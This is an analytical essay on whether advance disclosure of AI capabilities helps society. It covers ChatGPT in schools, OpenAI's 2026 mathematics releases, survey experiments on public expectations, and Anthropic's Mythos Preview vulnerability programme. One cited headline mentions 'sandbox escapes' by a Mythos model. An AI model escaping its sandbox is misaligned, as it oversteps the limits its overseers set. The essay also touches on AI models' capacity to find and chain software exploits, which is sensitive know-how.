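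The article's sources are anonymous, worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, and "many" could mean a majority or a vocal minority. The article also doesn't measure how much better the hidden models are. But in the replies Mills quotes, the companies don't dispute the gap. OpenAI mentioned new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even to its own disadvantage. If the worried employees are right, the usual case for releasing early fails for these models, and the public could learn about them only from what the companies disclose.

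### ChatGPT reaches schools

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, in the middle of the school year. Within weeks pupils were using it to write essays. Los Angeles blocked it on school networks in December, and New York City, which has the largest school district in the United States, did the same in early January.

Secrecy explains little of this. OpenAI had described GPT-3, the family of models behind ChatGPT, in 2020, and had let anyone in supported countries sign up for it since November 2021. A determined pupil could have used it to produce a passable essay a year before most teachers had heard of the technology. ChatGPT made doing so free and as easy as sending a text message. OpenAI, which had launched ChatGPT as a "research preview", was surprised too by how many people used it.

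Teachers were affected most at first, since they had to rewrite assignments and marking rules during term. The New York ban covered school devices and networks, so it did little to stop pupils with their own phones. The city dropped it in May. Schools also hoped that software would identify machine-written essays, but the detector that OpenAI released in January 2023 caught only 26% of AI-written text in the company's tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it that July. Cheating may have increased less than teachers feared. In surveys of American high schools by the Stanford researchers Victor Lee and Denise Pope, about as many pupils admitted to cheating in 2023 as before.

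A general announcement would probably not have helped, because schools had effectively already had one, but a direct warning might have. If OpenAI had sent school districts a set of homework questions with the model's answers in the summer of 2022, teachers could have moved some essays into the classroom before term began. They might not have done so, since New York took more than four months to settle on a policy even when ChatGPT was widely covered in the news.

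Secrecy did affect how well schools could prepare for the next model. While they were writing rules for ChatGPT, OpenAI already had GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, while the model behind ChatGPT had scored around the bottom tenth. A school that decided in January to set harder questions because ChatGPT was bad at them had about two months before that plan stopped working.

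### Hundreds of proofs in one evening

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics, all produced by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Of the 372 problems, 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

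Mathematicians had some warning. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* disclosed that the model behind the 8 September Navier–Stokes announcement had now solved more than 100 long-standing problems. The pace had surprised OpenAI's own mathematicians, and the company was discussing how to tell the community so as to "prepare and adapt the field". The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) reported this the next day. Anyone following closely therefore had 15 days' notice that a large release was coming.

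OpenAI's notice gave no details of the results, so a mathematician couldn't tell whether her own problem was among them. It also left people with the wrong idea of the cost. The Navier–Stokes proof had taken some 10,000 AI agents and millions of dollars of computing, according to a *Scientific American* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Someone who knew about that proof could reasonably have expected AI to solve a few famous problems a year, at great expense. But in October, almost every result took only one agent and one prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* put the average at about three hours of computing on its top ChatGPT subscription, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000 per result.

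The results surprised even leading specialists. One paper proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly prime numbers are spaced. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought such a result was "complete science fiction". An unreleased Anthropic model proved the full hypothesis the following month.

Others lost a problem they had worked on for years. Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, had known her. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can give even slightly better approximate answers than current methods do. OpenAI's model proved it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes Moshkovitz as saying that the paper was impossible to read without AI help.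 She used Astra, another OpenAI model, to gather its main claims, which were spread throughout the text. Experts interviewed for The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) thought graduate students would suffer most.

Earlier notice couldn't have prevented all of these losses. Moshkovitz would still have lost her problem to the model. But notice can reduce wasted effort, such as a student's decision in late September to start a thesis on a question that the model had already answered. A bare list of solved problems would have been enough to prevent that. It would also have annoyed mathematicians, who want to see proofs. And the most useful list would have been only days old, since OpenAI dated its Unique Games paper 23 September and its paper on the primes 30 September.

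The 15 days did improve the release. OpenAI's approach had prompted nine mathematicians to form AGMAI, a group independent of the company. The group asked the profession for advice and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published a week before the release, told AI companies to publish results as soon as possible, write them up readably, report how many problems the model had failed to solve, and pay for efforts to understand the proofs. OpenAI did publish the number of problems it had tried, about 4,000, and promised to fund workshops and conferences. But it supplied the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten results, though the group had wanted them for every result. The group had also wanted readable papers, and Moshkovitz's experience shows that at least one was far from readable.

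Martin Hairer, one of the nine, had already called the company's effort to engage with mathematicians "belated and minimal" in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026). The group could help decide how results were released, but OpenAI had stated that the group would not advise it on the pace of its internal work in mathematics, according to *OpenAI створює консультативну групу з математики* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report. AGMAI nevertheless asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. OpenAI replied in effect that it needed such tests to build better tools for scientists, and said it was working to release the model.

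OpenAI started training this model on 28 August, so even complete openness from the first day would have given mathematicians only 39 days' warning. That is long enough to organise a committee, and the field did start to react quickly. Mathematicians held a summit on doctoral training in September, and 32 of them met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October to discuss research. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends new ways of judging and hiring mathematicians, some of which departments could adopt at once, and warns that the changes may temporarily increase faculty workloads. But a doctorate takes years, so giving students time to choose a different thesis or career would have required forecasting the model's abilities before it existed.

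## Does telling people about coming AI change what they expect?

Experiments suggest that telling people about coming AI makes them a little more worried but hardly changes when they expect it to arrive or what they want governments to do. Most of these experiments gave people a short text to read and questioned them straight afterwards. Surveys taken before and after ChatGPT's release found much bigger changes in opinion. But people could use ChatGPT as well as read about it, and it is hard to tell from the surveys which mattered more.

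### Forecasts of job losses

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the most direct test, published as *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to replace people in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. One read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, another in 2030, and the third in 2060. The fourth group, a control, got no date.

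Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and rated how worried they were about losing work. They also gave their views on policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were modestly more worried about technological unemployment than the control group. They did not support any of the policies more than the control group did, and their estimates of when jobs would be lost moved only slightly, if at all. A nearer date did not worry people more than a distant one. *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a press release from Menon's university, UC Merced, reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry when the researchers looked at each group separately.

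Menon and Zhang suspect that the 2060 forecast seemed more believable. But the result is odd because, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, people were asked about losing work within the next decade, and a forecast for 2060 gives nobody a reason to worry about that. Perhaps the text mainly reminded people that automation exists, and the date made little difference.

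Chance may also have played a part. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. A comparison between two groups of that size will usually detect a difference of 0.16 standard deviations but will often miss a smaller one. A difference of 0.16 would move someone from the middle of the control group to about the 56th percentile of worry. Combining the three forecast groups makes the comparison more sensitive, so it can detect a small effect that two of the three separate comparisons miss.

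An experiment like this measures how people respond to one piece of information on the day they get it, not the effect of ten announcements over three years. By March 2024, ChatGPT had also been in the news for more than a year, so one more text probably added little to what participants had already heard. The same text might have had more effect in 2021.

The texts also offered predictions without evidence, and Menon and Zhang did not test whether a more credible forecaster would have persuaded more people. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people respond to unsupported public forecasts than about how they respond to test results or demonstrations. People may be sensible to dismiss an unsupported claim that their jobs will vanish in two years. ScienceBlog reports that the researchers want later studies to examine reactions to specific AI systems.

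The results on policy are weaker evidence about expectations than they look, because people can expect a problem and still dislike a proposed solution. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that 48% of elected local officials expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their area by 2050, but only 24% thought a universal basic income would be good for the country.

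### Headlines and first-hand use

News headlines can also make people more worried about AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read headlines presenting AI as a possible catastrophe, while others read about harms it already causes or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more than catastrophe did.

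This removes one objection to early disclosure, that talk of future systems would distract the public from the problems of current ones. It doesn't show that anyone's expectations about future systems became more accurate. A headline can raise concern about a subject just by bringing it to mind, and that concern may fade within days.

Using a system may leave a deeper impression. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks of the kind they did at work, and let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT. Those people finished faster and wrote better. They also became more concerned and more excited about AI. Both feelings faded, but two months later they were still 1.6 times as likely as the others to be using ChatGPT in their jobs.

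The experiment gives some support to Sutskever's claim that AI has to be shown. But it had no group that only read about ChatGPT, so it doesn't establish that using a system works better than reading a good description. It also measured how people responded to a tool they could use at work the next day. People who watch a demonstration of a model they can't use might be just as impressed but have nothing to practise on.

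### Warnings about deepfakes

When OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, Solaiman and colleagues hoped people would use the time to become a little more mistrustful of what they read. Researchers have since tested a similar idea with deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos or recordings of real people.

John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow ran two such experiments for *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022). They warned some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings made people more likely to dismiss videos as fake, including genuine ones, and didn't make them better at telling fake videos from real ones.

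The harm done by a general warning depends on how common fakes are. Suppose that one video in 20 is fake, and that a warning makes viewers ten percentage points more likely to reject any video they see. Out of 1,000 videos, they will reject five more of the 50 fakes and 95 more of the 950 genuine ones. If half of all videos were fake, they would reject 50 more fakes and 50 more genuine videos. A general warning therefore does the most damage to trust in real material when it is issued long before a technique is widespread, which counts against the view that earlier warnings are always better.

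Other kinds of warning have a similar side effect. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media coverage of misinformation, and tips on judging news on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced people's belief in false claims, but also in true ones.

METR was right that people who don't know what image generators can do may believe the first forgery they see. But people who learn only that forgeries exist can only respond by doubting everything. A warning that includes a way to check avoids this. For example, someone who is told that criminals can now copy voices, and to hang up and call back on a number they already have, can check a suspicious call from their daughter instead of guessing whether it is really her.

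### Before and after ChatGPT

Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 local officials in the United States in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT, and 504 a year later. They found large changes:

| Share of local officials who | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| thought government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans only | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats only | 75% | 84% |
| expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
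| expected it to be positive | 37% | 22% |

These shifts are much larger than any Menon and Zhang produced with a short text. They also occurred among decision-makers, although only 30% of the officials thought they were likely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to do so.

The technology behind ChatGPT was already public knowledge when the first officials answered. That suggests OpenAI's earlier announcements had not reached them, or had not meant much to them until they could try the technology. But the year between the surveys also included GPT-4, the rival chatbots from Microsoft and Google, and an open letter in which leading researchers and executives called for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. Officials could have become more pessimistic by reading the news without ever using ChatGPT, and Hatz and colleagues say they can't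 rule out such influences.

The AIMS (AI, Morality, and Sentience) survey found a similar shift among the general public. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) compares 1,232 American adults surveyed at the end of 2021 with a new sample of 1,169 surveyed in the spring of 2023. The second group was more likely to think that AI systems had minds, felt more threatened by them, and cared more about their welfare. One in five believed that some AI was already sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences.

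ChatGPT was again only one of several possible causes. In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, had said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and needed legal protection, and his claim was reported worldwide. Hardly anyone outside Google could use LaMDA at the time, so this was an accidental disclosure of an unreleased system. It may have persuaded some people of something that most scientists thought was false, so evidence that an announcement changed opinions does not show that it made them more accurate.

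Forecasts of when sentient AI would arrive also got shorter overall, but the median was five years in both rounds. Because the rounds were 17 months apart, an answer of "five years" meant a later date in 2023 than in 2021. People may have said "five years" to mean "fairly soon" rather than to give a forecast.

### How the question changes the answer

Surveys about future AI are very sensitive to wording. Another AIMS survey in 2023 asked when artificial general intelligence would exist, without defining it, and the median answer was two years. The Sentience Institute, which runs AIMS, also found that 71% of respondents supported regulation that slows AI development, while 37% opposed it when asked about opposition instead. The two figures add up to 108%, so some people must have been agreeing with the question however it was worded.

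Swedes looked far more sceptical a year later. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, surveyed a random sample of the population and got 1,026 replies. Only 28.4% thought AI would ever lead to machines that do all types of jobs as well as people, and most of those put it more than 20 years away. Yet 33.9% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. The two views are compatible if, for example, you think a superintelligence would still be a poor nurse, but some respondents had probably never compared the two questions.

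The same people had much firmer expectations about medicine, with 82.6% expecting AI to bring major medical breakthroughs, typically within six to ten years. A new drug may be easier to picture than a machine that can do any job. If so, a company that wants people to understand a new model should describe how it will affect things they know, such as how long it takes to get a diagnosis, as well as how close the model is to general intelligence.

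Because of these problems, a single survey is a poor way to judge whether announcements have worked. Repeating the same question in later surveys is better, because any flaws in its wording stay the same.

### The gap between insiders and everyone else

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked the American public and staff at Anthropic, which published the study, mostly the same questions. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed sharply about the future. Among staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, while 5% of American workers did.

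The public sample was large, at 10,980 people, but it came from an online panel that people choose to join. 박정환 (2026) notes in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean account of the study, that the percentages leave out the 12% to 21% of adults, depending on the question, who answered "don't know". Counting them would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%. The 1,334 staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip questions.

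AI companies had been making announcements for years by then, but the survey can't show whether the announcements failed, because nobody knows what the public would have expected without them. The figure could have been 15%, or still 39%.

Part of the gap also comes from things nobody had announced. Anthropic's staff work with models the public has never seen, so even an attentive newspaper reader would know less than they do. And people who expect rapid progress are more likely to take a job at an AI company, where they then have a financial interest in being right.

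Anthropic's staff and the public may also learn different things from the same technology. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, against 26% of other US adults. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of American adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. But someone who asks a chatbot to polish emails sees much less of what it can do than someone who gives it a day's programming work.

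A gap doesn't show which side is wrong, either. Outside experts are often more cautious than company staff. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert said 2050, assuming it happened this century, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predicting events) said 2047. That is a much harder test than one great discovery, so the answers don't contradict those of Anthropic's staff, but they show that well-informed people can expect slow change. On the narrower question of a Nobel-level discovery, the staff already look closer to the truth, since an Anthropic model proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

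### Did the announcements of 2026 move anyone?

The best evidence on announcing a model without releasing it comes from *The AI expectations gap*, which reports two polls that asked the public the same questions. The first was in August 2026, and the second surveyed 7,613 adults between 17 and 24 September. Between the two, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The share of respondents expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%.

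The samples are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain a five-point rise. The rise was also in expectations about discoveries, which a famous proof should change more than people's expectations about their own jobs. But this answer moved the most out of many, and the biggest change in a long list is usually partly luck. The pollsters also didn't ask whether people had heard of the proof. The rise is suggestive evidence that a striking result can shift public expectations by a few points in weeks, even when nobody can use the model.

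Expectations about AI's wider effects moved less. The Forecasting Research Institute asks people to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 means a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), 8 a technology of the century (such as electricity), and 9 a technology of the millennium (such as agriculture). Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters who answered both times, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public.

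All three groups lived through the same nine months of announcements, but people who follow the subject closely or forecast for a living changed their minds more than the public did. They also respond to disappointing news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their predicted dates for AGI later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. So disclosure seems to inform an attentive minority. How much it helps everyone else depends on whether that minority passes the news on in a form other people can use.

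The panel's answers about one benchmark suggest that the public is missing how fast AI could improve over the longer term. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. When the survey began in April, that length was an hour and a half. The public's median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours, close to the experts' 3.4. But the public expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks in 2037, while experts expected it in 2030 and superforecasters in 2028.

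The public expected AI to go from 1.5 to 3 hours between late April and December, which is one doubling in a little over eight months. At that pace AI would reach eight hours around the end of 2027, ten years before the public expects it to. The experts' answers are inconsistent in the same way, but less so, and some caution is reasonable because trends do slow down. Still, by 8 May a preview of Mythos had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, more than the public expected by December.

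The public thus had a fairly good idea of where AI stood and where it would be in a few months, but differed much more from the experts about where continued progress would lead. People who hear that a new model can do X learn about the present, which they already understand quite well. They might learn more from hearing how long it took to get from half of X to X, and when the developer expects to reach twice X.

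### Do small steps dull the response?

Staged disclosure may lead to habituation, because small steps are easier to ignore as well as easier to adapt to. If each new model looks only slightly better than the last, no single one may seem worth discussing, and people could end up accepting a system that would have alarmed them had it arrived all at once.

The best experimental evidence for something like this is about the climate. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) showed some people gradually rising winter temperatures and others whether a lake had frozen each winter. Both sets of data reflected the same trend, but the lake group judged the impact of climate change to be greater, by 0.40 standard deviations across 799 participants. That difference would move someone from the middle of the temperature group to about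 its 66th percentile. Follow-up experiments suggested that yes-or-no data create an illusion of a sudden shift.

The experiment showed that people underrate a gradual change even when they see the whole record at once. This isn't strictly habituation, because their response had no time to wear off. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019), by Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, is more relevant evidence of responses fading over time. They analysed more than two billion Twitter posts and found that people stopped remarking on unusual temperatures once these had recurred for a few years. People seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier. Extreme temperatures still put them in a bad mood, however, so they had not got used to the weather even though they had stopped talking about it.

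AI benchmark scores can rise gradually, as global temperatures do, and even developers can lose sight of the total change. OpenAI justified releasing the full GPT-2 by citing the small rise in credibility over the previous model size. Measured from the 355-million-parameter model, the rise would have been more than four times as large.

But AI progress also produces plenty of yes-or-no events. A model proving the Riemann hypothesis would be one. Though ChatGPT was a modest technical advance, for most people it was when computers started answering them in sentences. Public attention to AI may depend more on events like these than on how finely a company divides its releases. A company can also choose which kind of fact to announce. The same model might score four points higher on a security test and now be able to find working attacks on a browser you use, and the second fact will probably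 leave a stronger impression.

Polls give little sign that the public has become less alarmed. In 2023, 49% of AIMS respondents thought AI was developing too fast. In October 2026, 64% of respondents to an AP-NORC poll thought so, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The surveys used different methods, so the exact difference means little, but YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found growing concern in September 2026. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported a survey of more than 7,300 adults in which overall feeling about AI scored 42 out of 100, below neutral. Respondents expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs.

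These polls count against the idea that gradual release makes people content. They are compatible with the pattern Moore and colleagues found, in which people stay unhappy but stop treating each new extreme as news. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and still ignore the announcement of the next model.

If people compare each model mainly with the last few, developers could counteract this by also reporting its results next to those of a model from three or four years earlier. For example, if the length of tasks that models can complete doubles with each half-yearly release, it grows 64-fold in three years.

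## Does advance notice lead anyone to act?

Some people act on advance notice of an AI capability. In the best-documented cases, though, they also got early access to the model, so it is hard to tell what effect the warning had by itself.

### OpenAI's notices of 2024 and 2025

On 15 February 2024 OpenAI previewed Sora, a model that makes video from a written description. It showed clips up to a minute long, gave access to safety testers and some artists, and said it wanted the public to have a sense of what was coming. About a week later the film-maker Tyler Perry told *The Hollywood Reporter* that he had halted an $800 million expansion of his Atlanta studio because of what he had seen. OpenAI opened Sora to paying customers on 9 December, so Perry had nearly ten months' notice.

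Perry acted on the preview, but it is less clear that he was right to. OpenAI had chosen the clips, and the version it sold in December could only make videos of up to 20 seconds. Perry could decide quickly because he owned the studio.

On 29 March 2024, OpenAI announced that its Voice Engine model could copy a voice from a 15-second recording. It gave only a few partners access and urged banks to stop letting customers log in by voice. Santander and Halifax still used voice checks that November, when the BBC reporter Shari Vahl got past them with an AI copy of her own voice. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted voiceprints, and he called this crazy.

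The invented bank in the earlier example needed 14 months to replace its voice login, and some real banks still had not replaced theirs after 16 months. Neither Vahl's test nor Altman's remark shows how many other banks had done so. OpenAI's restraint gave banks no real lead time, because other companies were already selling voice cloning. The journalist Joseph Cox had used it to get into his own Lloyds Bank account in February 2023.

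In 2025 OpenAI warned of two dangers before it had finished the models concerned. On 18 June it said it expected coming models to reach the "High" level of biological capability in its safety rules, meaning they could help people with basic training make known biological threats. It released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High, 29 days later. On 10 December it gave a similar warning about hacking, and 57 days later it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity.

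OpenAI acted on both forecasts by adding safeguards to the models. There is little evidence that anyone else changed their plans because of the forecasts. A month is enough time for a company to switch on filters it has already built, but very little time for a hospital or a laboratory supplier to respond.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 is a better test, because the company named the people it wanted to act, gave them the means, and later published figures on the results. Anthropic said in the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It expected other developers, some of them perhaps less careful, to have such models before long, so it wanted defenders to find and repair as many flaws as they could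 first.

The announcement gave examples of flaws that Mythos Preview had found. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user's account. The software's maintainers had patched all of these flaws by the time of the announcement.

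The named partners were the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, and four of the largest technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon, through its cloud business. Many had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software. It also promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned.

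Governments were quick to hold meetings and issue warnings. In the week of the announcement, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the heads of the largest American banks to a meeting about Mythos Preview, Bloomberg reported. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and found that it was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

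Some agencies also responded to the news by issuing instructions. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* drew on a series of warnings from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to give organisations in Northern Ireland five urgent steps to follow.

It is harder to establish what banks changed than whom they met. In Anthropic's one example from a bank, Mythos Preview helped a partner stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. That is useful, but it has little to do with finding software flaws.

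Anthropic then widened access in steps:

| 2026 | Who could use what |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview |
| Early June | About 150 more organisations joined them |
| June | The public could use Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class |
| 6 October | Security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest available models, with fewer restrictions |

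The figure of 150 comes from OffSeq's *Anthropic Expanding Mythos Access to 150 New Organizations*. Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026) also covers the June expansion. In October, Anthropic brought in 11 firms to help protect industrial equipment (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). By 10 November it had released Mythos 5.2, which was even better at finding flaws, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026).

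The public got a model of this class roughly eight to twelve weeks after learning that one existed, which is too little time for an organisation that sets its budget once a year. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, and it released Fable 5 less than six weeks later. Attackers got less than the partners had, because Anthropic uses classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests) and loosens them only for professionals it has vetted.

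### From discovery to repair

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, and that several partners were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Anthropic was meanwhile using the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. These results are easier to follow because it published a count for each stage. The model flags a possible flaw, and one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it and judges its severity. Anthropic then reports the flaw to the maintainers, who write and release a patch. Users are protected only once they install it.

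By 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

The totals for flaws of every severity show how the work went over the following five months. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message in which an Oracle engineer copied the first version of Anthropic's online tally. The November figures come from Anthropic's own updated count (Anthropic, 2026).

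| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%. But the number of unpatched flaws tripled, because Anthropic reported about 21 new ones a day while maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the rest, even if Anthropic reported no more.

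That calculation is too pessimistic in one way, since not every report needs a patch. By November Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside review, and some of those were false alarms. Others described flaws already reported, or real bugs that the maintainers saw no reason to fix. But the calculation is also too optimistic, because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, and a hospital that hasn't installed the fix is no safer than before. It may even be in more danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

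### Why repairs fell behind

Mythos Preview made software flaws easy to find but didn't make the rest of the work much easier. A company can run many copies of a model on a thousand projects at once. The few people who understand each program then have to confirm each reported flaw, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, test it and release it. Anthropic found that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

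Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and other people's AI tools had been flooding them with poor bug reports since before Glasswing began. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. In effect, they were asking for less notice of flaws in their own software, which makes sense if they already had more warnings than they could handle.

Companies that repair their own code did much better. Anthropic's Claude Security helps business customers scan their software and proposes fixes. In the first three weeks after its launch, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, even though it ran on a weaker model than Mythos. These customers employed the people who could approve a change, and they didn't have to persuade a stranger that the problem was real.

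Anthropic's spending may not have helped with repairs. It offered up to 25 times as much in free use of the model as the $4 million in cash it gave to organisations supporting open-source maintainers. The comparison is a little unfair, because partners could use the model to write patches as well as to find flaws. But $4 million is a small sum to spread among the maintainers of the world's open-source software. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that experts were still calling repair the real bottleneck in October.

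That month Anthropic began sending unreviewed reports to projects that asked for them, through a service called OSS Scanner. Maintainers get the reports sooner but have to do the checking themselves. The early results for curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data, were poor. Its maintainers published 34 of the reports and decided that 19 did not describe security flaws. They rated six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. Curl's code has had unusually close scrutiny, so a less examined project might benefit more from the service.

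Claude's severity ratings don't help maintainers much in deciding what to fix first. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Reporting delays also waste effort. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

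### A cross-check, and what it leaves out

Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, and has followed Glasswing since April because he doubted Anthropic's claims. His November count, published in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), is much less flattering than Anthropic's. He compared the 37,966 flagged flaws with 217 fixes and called the result a staggering failure. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeated the figure of 217 in the trade press.

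The count of 217 fixes comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, where most entries are still anonymous because Anthropic names the project and the type of bug only after the period for private repair has ended. Anthropic counts patches separately on its dashboard. Between early September and 2 November, the number of fixes in the ledger rose from 202 to 217, while the dashboard total rose from 421 to 629. The ledger most likely lags behind the dashboard, though Garrity suspects that Anthropic hasn't checked its records properly. Anthropic could settle the matter by explaining the difference.

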